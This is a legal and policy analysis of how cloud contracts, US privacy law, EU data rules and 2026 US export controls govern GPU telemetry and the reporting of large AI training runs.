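In the August 2023 version of its privacy notice, Google Cloud defined "Service Data" narrowly, as "personal information" that it collects or generates while providing and administering its cloud services. That would include a record that a named engineer started 64 servers, but probably not the power draw of one GPU among 10,000 rented by a company. The answer is less clear when a researcher rents a single GPU in her own name. Many GPU readings therefore seem to fall outside both of Google's categories.

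AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) likewise covers personal information and excludes content. Its *Service Terms* (11 May 2026) partly fill the gap by defining "Individualized Usage Data" as data about a customer's use of AWS services that is "specifically identified with" the customer's account. A GPU's power readings would qualify if AWS stores them with the account number.

AWS and Google revise these documents often. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer AWS agreement dated 14 August 2026. The Google definition of Customer Data quoted here comes from a 2025 version of its terms. Google Cloud (2026) lists the changes since then, which mostly concern billing and Google's office software. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave have their own terms, so conclusions about AWS and Google may not apply to them.

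### What the providers may do with telemetry

Google states its purposes more explicitly than AWS does, at least for Service Data. In its privacy notice dated 15 October 2026, quoted by ConductAtlas, Google describes using algorithms "to recognize patterns in Service Data" and combining that data with information from its other products. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Privacy*, Google uses Service Data mainly to deliver services, bill customers, check their credit and maintain security, and keeps most of it for up to 180 days. If Google applied the same limit to GPU readings, an investigator would have about six months to reconstruct a training run.

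| Purpose | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Charges for use of its services | Determines usage with its own measurement tools |
| Security | May suspend use that it reasonably considers a security risk | Uses Service Data for security |
| Product improvement | May use information about how customers use its services to improve them | Uses Service Data for internal analysis of its products and operations |
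| Aggregate statistics | No specific limit in the general terms | May aggregate or anonymise Service Data to remove personal information |
| Disclosure to authorities | Restricted for content, but with no matching promise for telemetry | Restricted for confidential information, which may not include telemetry |

Whether classification fits these purposes depends on why the provider does it. If AWS classified jobs to place communication-heavy ones on neighbouring servers, it would be improving its service, which its terms expressly allow. Detecting cryptocurrency mining is also easy to justify, because AWS bans mining and Google requires prior written approval for it.

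Reporting large training runs to a regulator is harder to justify under these terms, because it doesn't improve the service and training a large model doesn't in itself break either company's general terms. AWS promises not to disclose content unless the law or a binding order requires it, and to notify the customer where it legally can, but it has not promised to keep telemetry from governments. A customer who objected to a voluntary report based on power readings would find little support in the standard agreement and would have to rely on privacy or trade-secret law.

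Amazon and Google both develop AI models, so either could also classify workloads to learn what its competitors are building. AWS reserves the right to develop products that compete with its customers' products, but it promises not to use their content or Individualized Usage Data to do so.

That promise doesn't cover data that AWS no longer identifies with an account. An average over thousands of small customers would reveal little about any of them. But if only two AWS customers were training on more than 10,000 GPUs, AWS's own model developers, or either customer, could learn a good deal from the average length of those runs.

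AWS used to have a separate category for some of this data. In its June 2020 agreement, AWS (2021) reserved the right to process "Service Attributes" for billing and administration, for support, and to investigate fraud, abuse and violations of the agreement. An older copy in a US securities filing has the same clause, but the June 2026 agreement doesn't. The clause mainly concerned where AWS could process the data, so removing it may not have changed what AWS is allowed to do, but customers lost a short list of purposes that they could have held AWS to.

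### Four borderline records

The line between content and telemetry is hardest to draw for records that describe a customer's program without copying it.

| Record | Is it customer content? |
|---|---|
| Job name typed by the customer | No in the provider's own job or machine labels; yes in a scheduler that the customer runs |
| Kernel name | Probably, if someone extracts it from the customer's program |
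| Crash dump | Yes, if it contains the customer's memory |
| Memory-use curve | Probably not, unless the customer sends it to the provider |

If an engineer puts a job name such as "70b-pretrain-run3" in a tag on a rented server, neither AWS nor Google Cloud treats it as content. AWS excludes tags, resource identifiers and "similar items", and Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* exclude project names and "other resource fields". Both companies advise customers not to put confidential information in these fields. If the engineer enters the same name in a Slurm scheduler on her company's rented servers, it is stored in the company's own database and counts as content.

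Kernel names often come from NVIDIA's libraries and are the same for thousands of customers. Engineers also write their own kernels, whose names might describe an unpublished method. In either case the name is part of software that the customer placed on the machine, so a provider that extracted it would be taking content. Google's communication plugin, CoMMA, is a less clear case. It runs inside the customer's job, but Google supplies it, and it records standard operations and their timing.

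The definitions also don't clearly cover a kernel trace that a customer sends to support engineers. AWS's definition covers material that customers transfer for processing, storage or hosting "by the Services", which may not include a file attached to a support request.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved when the program fails. On a training server, it could include weights, training examples and passwords. It is the most sensitive of the four records and the easiest to classify, because it reproduces data that the customer put on the machine. If a host server fails and the provider's software saves the host's memory, AWS may still look at content in the dump when this is "necessary to maintain or provide the Services". Under that term, an engineer could use the dump to find the fault, but not to learn which model the customer was training. A short fault message such as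 an Xid error contains none of the program's memory and is much closer to telemetry.

The memory-use curve is the hardest case because it can reveal the model's approximate size. Both companies count derived data as content only if the customer or its users derive it. The provider's measured curve and its estimate of the model's size are therefore probably not content.

However, the provider usually gets memory readings from an agent inside the customer's machine. If the customer installs Google's agent and sends the readings to Google's monitoring service, they meet Google's definition of Customer Data, because the customer is providing them through a Google service. The same readings would then have more protection than if Google had measured them from outside the machine. These definitions seem to have been written without such readings in mind.

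### Metadata or trade secret

Heim and colleagues use the term "non-confidential" for the information that providers would use to classify workloads and estimate compute. They regard it as essentially metadata, and they want providers to state in their terms of service what they collect. Their case rests partly on the fact that providers already have most of this information.

AWS and Google don't meet that standard. Neither lists GPU readings in its general terms. Google's technical documentation describes many of the readings that customers can view, but it doesn't limit what Google may do with them.

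Customers can respond that some of these readings reveal trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Developers of the most advanced models often keep their parameter counts secret, but a complete communication trace could reveal them. Training schedules are also valuable, because a rival who knew that one job had run on 10,000 GPUs from January to April could guess when a new model would appear.

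That the provider already has the information doesn't settle the matter. A bank knows its customers' balances but isn't free to publish them.

The customers' argument is much stronger for a second-by-second record of memory use than for the monthly total of GPU-hours on a bill. It is weakest for tags, because customers wrote them after the provider had advised leaving out anything confidential.

### Confidentiality clauses

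Google Cloud's published terms require each party to protect information that the other discloses to it if the information is marked confidential or would normally be considered so. Each party may use this information only to exercise its rights and fulfil its obligations under the agreement. Customer Data generally counts as confidential. If GPU readings did too, Google could give them to a regulator only in response to a legal demand.

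The clause's wording allows arguments on both sides. Google could argue that the customer never disclosed the readings, since Google took them with its own equipment. The clause also exempts information the recipient develops independently. The customer could reply that Google learned the model's size only because the customer ran it on Google's machines, and that any developer would consider that information confidential.

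AWS's confidentiality clause binds only the customer, who must keep AWS's confidential information secret during the agreement and for five years afterwards. AWS makes separate promises about content but accepts no general duty of confidentiality to customers in the standard agreement. A customer that wants one has to negotiate it, for example in a separate non-disclosure agreement.

AWS also treats the existence and content of its negotiations with a customer as confidential. A large AI developer that persuaded AWS to limit its use of telemetry couldn't normally tell anyone, which may be one reason so little is known about the terms such customers get.

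### What a provider may investigate

Google Cloud reserves the right to investigate "any potential violation" of its acceptable-use policy, which may include reviewing the customer's applications and data. A provider that can review a customer's data in these circumstances can presumably also look at the customer's power readings. AWS can require customers to supply information about their content to verify that they are complying with the agreement.

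These powers apply only when the customer may have broken a rule. The clearest example is mining cryptocurrency, and another is violating export controls. American export controls generally don't restrict renting out computing power, according to Mondaq, but official guidance indicates that they may apply when certain customers rent it to train AI models. A provider with such a customer would have a contractual reason to find out whether its GPUs were training a model.

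A false declaration could also give the provider a reason to investigate. Information that customers submit through the AWS website, including in requests for higher usage limits, must be accurate and "not misleading". If a customer declared a chatbot in such a request but then appeared to be training a model, AWS could ask for an explanation under the existing agreement, even though AWS allows training.

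Splitting a job among several accounts may breach the contract too, depending on the motive. Google forbids customers from using multiple accounts as if they were one to avoid fees or get around usage limits. A customer that split a job only to stay below a regulator's reporting threshold might not be in breach.

False alarms matter because the penalties can be severe. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable-use policy before suspending service. AWS can suspend service immediately on notice if it "reasonably" determines that the customer has committed a material breach or that the customer's use could expose AWS to liability. AWS customers still owe charges during a suspension. At $5 per GPU-hour, those charges would come to $1.2 million a day for 10,000 reserved GPUs. Most of a classifier's alarms can be false when few jobs are training, so an alarm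 alone would be a poor basis for suspending a customer.

Google already has more explicit monitoring clauses for other products. For its generative AI services, it tells customers that it uses automated tools to detect abuse and may log prompts if it finds signs of a violation. For some of its paid software, customers must let Google measure their usage and may not interfere with the measurements. A provider could write a similar clause for rented GPUs, naming the readings it uses and the kinds of work it looks for. Customers would then know about the monitoring before they signed, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

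### Negotiated terms for large customers

The companies most likely to train very large models are the least likely to rent GPUs on standard terms. Google's published terms don't apply to a customer that has signed a separate offline agreement for the same account. Mondaq lists the points that typically matter in GPU rental contracts, including guaranteed supply, price adjustments, customised hardware, changes in regulation and early termination. Telemetry isn't on the list, which suggests that many customers worry more about getting GPUs than about who can see data on their power draw.

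A customer concerned about telemetry could ask the provider to list the readings it collects, delete the detailed ones after a fixed period, and treat anything that reveals a model's size or training schedule as confidential. The provider would probably want an exception for finding and repairing slow servers.

Whether these limits bind the provider depends on where the customer writes them down. At Google, a signed order form takes precedence over most of the standard terms. At AWS, conditions that a customer adds to its own purchase order have no effect, so the customer needs a separate agreement. Without one, the customer also has to accept later changes to the standard agreement, which AWS can make by posting a new version that takes effect at once. Material changes to Google's standard agreement usually take effect after 30 days.

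Customers who rent through a reseller have less control. If a customer's data is held under the reseller's account structure, Google Cloud handles that data according to its agreement with the reseller, which the customer may never have seen.

Using a product before its general release can also weaken a customer's contractual position. Google's data-processing terms generally don't apply to products in preview. AWS owns the information that customers provide about a preview service's performance, and may use it for its own purposes. A developer that tries a GPU service in preview could therefore give away performance data that it would later want to protect.

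## What the law allows and requires

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, a US federal privacy law, can forbid a cloud provider from showing telemetry to a government even if the provider's contract allows it. The Act limits what companies that carry, store or process other people's data may disclose. It distinguishes the contents of a communication (information about its "substance, purport, or meaning") from records about the customer, such as a name or a payment history.

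### Voluntary disclosure and legal process

Section 2702 generally forbids providers to disclose contents to anyone. For customer records, the ban covers only disclosure to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A provider can therefore give a customer's records to a private company, and apparently even to a foreign government, without breaking the Act. It can't volunteer the same records to the Commerce Department unless an exception applies. The relevant exceptions are:

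- the customer consents;
- the provider has to disclose the records to deliver the service or to protect its own rights or property;
- the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury;
- the government uses the legal process in section 2703.

A report that a foreign company is training a large model would rarely protect the provider's property or concern an emergency. The provider could ask for consent in its contract, though a court might not accept a vague clause about sharing data with authorities. Customers can sue a provider that knowingly breaks these rules.

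Section 2703 sets out what the government needs in order to compel disclosure:

| Information | Usual requirement | Likely examples from a GPU cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber records | A subpoena | Name, address, payment details, network addresses, length and type of service |
| Other customer records | A court order or a warrant | Power readings, traffic counts, fault logs |
| Contents | In practice, a warrant | Code, training data, weights |

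To get the court order, the government must offer "specific and articulable facts" indicating that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This requirement suits a prosecutor who already suspects a particular company, but not a regulator who wants a monthly list of every large customer.

The start and stop times of a rented server are harder to classify. The Act lets the government obtain "session times and durations" with a subpoena, and a rental could count as a session. If it does, the government could get these times, which are used for billing, more easily than the power readings from the same machines.

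Investigators can also tell a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the request. It covers only records the provider already has, so it can't recover detailed readings the provider has deleted.

### Whether the Act covers rented GPUs

The Act's definitions suggest that GPU rental services are usually covered and that GPU telemetry is usually a customer record, but no court appears to have decided either question.

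The Act covers any "remote computing service", which it defines as offering the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Renting virtual machines with GPUs to anyone who can pay fits that description well. A provider of bare-metal instances could argue that it leases equipment and the customer does the processing. A company that runs GPUs only for its own staff probably isn't serving the public. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company did not offer a public service by letting a contractor use its internal email system.

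*In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), a case about web browsing, offers the closest guidance on the difference between contents and records. The federal appeals court for the western states held that contents are the message a person intends to convey, while records include information about the message's characteristics that the communication generates. A GPU's power draw is a by-product of the customer's work, so it looks like a record. A rack reading that covers several customers may not pertain to any one of them. Kernel names from a customer's own program are much closer to contents.

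Many of the reporting proposals concern only foreign customers, but the legal analysis still has to include them. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the same appeals court held that the law protects foreign citizens' emails on American servers.

Some members of Congress seem to think providers need clearer permission to report suspected misuse. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said the bill would give American companies "the legal clarity they need" to report.

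### When telemetry is personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identified or identifiable people, not companies, so it probably doesn't cover the power draw of 10,000 GPUs that a company rents. Other readings from the same machines may be personal data. Google's Ops Agent can record who owns each process on a GPU, which often identifies an engineer. If a researcher rents one GPU in her own name, the utilization readings show when she works.

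Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dynamic IP address was personal data for a website operator that had legal means to identify the user. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key, but not necessarily for a recipient that can't identify anyone. The scheduler records that Alibaba and others publish with hashed user names could therefore be personal data for the publisher but, if the hashing is sound, not for readers.

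The GDPR lets providers use telemetry that contains personal data if they have a legal basis. A provider can rely on its contract to bill a customer, and usually on its legitimate interests to repair faults or stop abuse. It can also rely on a legal obligation under EU law or the law of a member state. An American reporting rule wouldn't qualify, so a provider that sent an engineer's usage records to the US government would need another basis, as well as a lawful way to transfer the data abroad. Providers must also delete personal data once they no longer need it, which makes it hard to justify keeping detailed records for years in case a regulator asks for them.

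In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that information isn't personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. The existing definition applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

### The Data Act and foreign governments

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, also covers data that isn't personal. It gives customers who switch cloud providers the right to take their "exportable data" with them. This includes metadata generated directly or indirectly by the customer's use of the service, which could well cover GPU power and utilization readings. It excludes data that would reveal the provider's trade secrets, so a provider could probably withhold the inputs to its failure forecasts. After the customer leaves and a retrieval period ends, the provider must erase the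 exportable data, so little might remain for an investigator six months later.

The Act gives less protection to a customer's trade secrets. To stop a provider from estimating the size of the customer's model, a customer has to rely mainly on its contract and the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. The directive allows a company to learn a secret by observing or testing an object in its lawful possession, unless it has a duty to limit what it learns. A provider could argue that it was only observing its own servers. A contract clause that made the readings confidential would weaken that argument considerably.

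Article 32 of the Data Act requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or member-state law. A foreign court or agency can normally get the data only under an international agreement. Without one, the demand must include reasons, be proportionate and specific, and be open to review by a court that can weigh the interests EU law protects. The provider must then hand over as little data as it can, and usually has to tell the customer first.

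A request for one suspect's GPU-hours could meet these conditions, but a standing order to report every large customer probably couldn't, because it names no suspect or offence. Since the CLOUD Act of 2018, however, American law has required providers under its jurisdiction to produce records they control, even if they store them abroad. A provider that keeps its European telemetry in an American database avoids part of this conflict, because Article 32 covers only data held in the EU, but this may worry European customers.

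The Commission's November 2025 proposal would also amend the Data Act, for example by letting companies withhold trade secrets that might leak to countries with weaker protection. Neither the current Data Act nor the proposed version requires cloud providers to report training runs. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the 10^25 threshold.

### The American reporting proposal of 2024

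In January 2021, President Trump signed an order that required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud providers' foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers under false names. Executive Order 14110 later required the department to propose that providers report large training runs by these customers. The department combined the two requirements in a proposal in January 2024.

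The first part would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep details such as their address, means of payment and IP addresses. The second would have required providers to report within 15 days if they knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could aid cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip.

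Nearly all the information in such a report was either on the bill or in the customer's own plans. The provider could have estimated the number of operations from GPU-hours without reading any counters. But it would also have had to know that the job was training and what the model could do, and telemetry doesn't show whether a model could help hackers. The department left the technical thresholds for later.

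The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version by December 2026, so the proposal binds nobody. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports but left the 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirement. A second Commerce proposal, from September 2024, would have required developers themselves to report large training runs and clusters every quarter, but it also seems to have stalled.

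A final rule would also have had to comply with the Stored Communications Act. A regulation can't override a statute, and section 2702 has no exception for reports that an agency requires by regulation alone.

### The 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department has since turned to export controls, which apply first to the chip and then to how its owner uses it. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to say that these controls didn't cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider ships no "commodity, software, or technology to the user". In May 2025 BIS warned that the controls could apply if a provider knew a customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

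In October 2023 BIS had also banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it was unclear whether the rule covered renting time on the chips to such a company. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries grew quickly to meet Chinese demand.

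The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts to supply that much computing power to such companies. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

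The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

A Chinese customer with the 512 GPUs from the earlier example would be below the limit. WilmerHale explains that BIS adds up the access of all covered companies at a data centre, so two such customers there would together exceed it. The customer with 10,000 GPUs would exceed it 13 times over.

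WilmerHale calls the rule's threshold "notably low". At 34% utilization, 760 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, though they could reach the European threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than the developers of the most advanced models.

### What the rule asks of a provider's records

To apply the limit, a data centre has to know how many chips of each type it has allocated to covered companies, which its allocation records already show. The data centre doesn't need utilization, power or communication readings, because the limit concerns access to chips, and an idle GPU apparently counts the same as a busy one.

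Information about a customer's ownership is harder to supply, and many providers will have to collect it for the first time. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter is treated as knowing about a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't supply this information.

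Three other parts of the rule depend on facts about the work itself:

- **Linked sites.** The limit applies across data centres that work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Traffic counts between sites would help to show whether they do.
- **Recommender systems.** The rule exempts computing power used only to rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter files a report. Telemetry can't establish this. A provider might notice readings typical of text generation and ask questions, but it would mostly depend on the customer's word.
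- **Work for someone else.** Holland & Knight point out that the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains a model for a Chinese company. The GPU readings would look the same whoever received the model.

BIS also claims that the 2023 ban already covered cases where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its "total compute". It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

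The result of the 50% test can depend on which records are used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 identical GPUs. A Chinese company rents 4,500 of them and runs them at 34% of peak, while other customers run the remaining 5,500 at 20%. Billing records would put the Chinese company below 50%, with 45% of the GPU-hours, but performance counters would show it performing 58% of the operations. Under NVIDIA's simpler version, it will stop selling to companies that rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

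A provider that wants to check whether its rentals since October 2023 complied with American export rules needs old allocation records. The rules generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years, but a provider that believed rentals were exempt may not have kept them all.

### Bills in Congress

BIS may not have had the power to make all of this rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it saw a gap in its powers. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

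The bill would settle BIS's authority but would not itself specify which readings providers must keep. Its reach also depends on how it defines cloud infrastructure services. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version's definition is too narrow.

Similar provisions may become law sooner through the annual defence bill. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill at that point. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated text that would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. Any separate bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again.

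Eastland reports that the same package includes the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent could provide this tracking, but TecnoAndroid points out that knowing where a chip is doesn't tell you who is using it.

| Duty | Status in early December 2026 | Records that would satisfy it | New collection? |
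|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for foreign customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently not final | Identity, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, to verify identity; no GPU readings |
| Reports of foreign training runs | Proposed in 2024, apparently not final | GPU type, instance-hours, dates, customer's declared purpose | Mostly reporting, but the provider has to ask about purpose |
| Licence above 12 million TPP | In force | Chips allocated to each customer, ownership, links between sites | Ownership checks; otherwise retention |
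| Test of more than 50% of compute | In force, according to BIS | GPU-hours for each customer, or counters if "compute" means operations | Retention for GPU-hours; often new collection for counters |
| Recommender exemption | In force | Customer's declaration and a report to BIS | Yes, about the customer's purpose |
| Monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in five countries | In force | Sales records showing product, quantity, TPP, buyer and destination | No, only reporting |
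| Location or inventory tracking under the Chip Security Act | Bill | Serial numbers and locations | Yes, where no agent or other tracking exists |

The five countries in the table are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of these duties clearly requires second-by-second readings from inside a server.

### Arguments over mandatory reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting can point out that voluntary reports to the American government may be illegal under section 2702, and that a provider that made them could lose customers to one that didn't. A legal duty would apply equally to competing providers, and Congress could write it to override the Stored Communications Act.

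Requiring providers to report to one agency would also help it detect training runs split across providers. If each provider had to report any customer with more than 30,000 H100s, a developer who used 38,000 at each of three providers in turn would appear in three reports to the same agency.

Privacy advocates can object that such reports give the government records on customers it has no reason to suspect, when the Stored Communications Act normally requires it to show a judge specific facts. A high reporting threshold answers much of this objection. Renting 760 H100s at $5 per GPU-hour costs about $91,000 a day, so very few individuals would appear in reports with a threshold at that level, and the reports could omit user names and command lines. This answer doesn't apply to the identity checks in the 2024 proposal, which would have covered a foreign student renting one GPU for an afternoon.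 The objection is therefore a good reason to treat reporting and identity checks separately.

Developers worry that a leaked report would reveal their training schedules. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and it lets agencies withhold confidential business information from people who request public records. These rules offer some protection, but they don't prevent hacking. The agency can limit the damage from a leak by requesting a range for the number of chips rather than an exact count, and by leaving memory and communication readings with the provider unless it opens an investigation.

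The effect on foreign customers is harder to predict. A European company may not want its American provider to report on it to the US government, and Article 32 gives it legal grounds to complain. Customers have also moved before. Chinese demand shifted to Southeast Asia after the chip controls, and NDTV Profit relays reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI later sought access through data centres in Europe.

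Rules that apply to a chip wherever it is used reduce the incentive to switch clouds, because a Malaysian provider with NVIDIA hardware has the same duties as an American provider in Malaysia. They also give customers a reason to buy chips from China instead. Congress could address part of the complaint by requiring reports on every customer above a certain size, American or foreign. The rules would no longer single out foreign companies, and the reports would cover the American developers who train many of the largest models.
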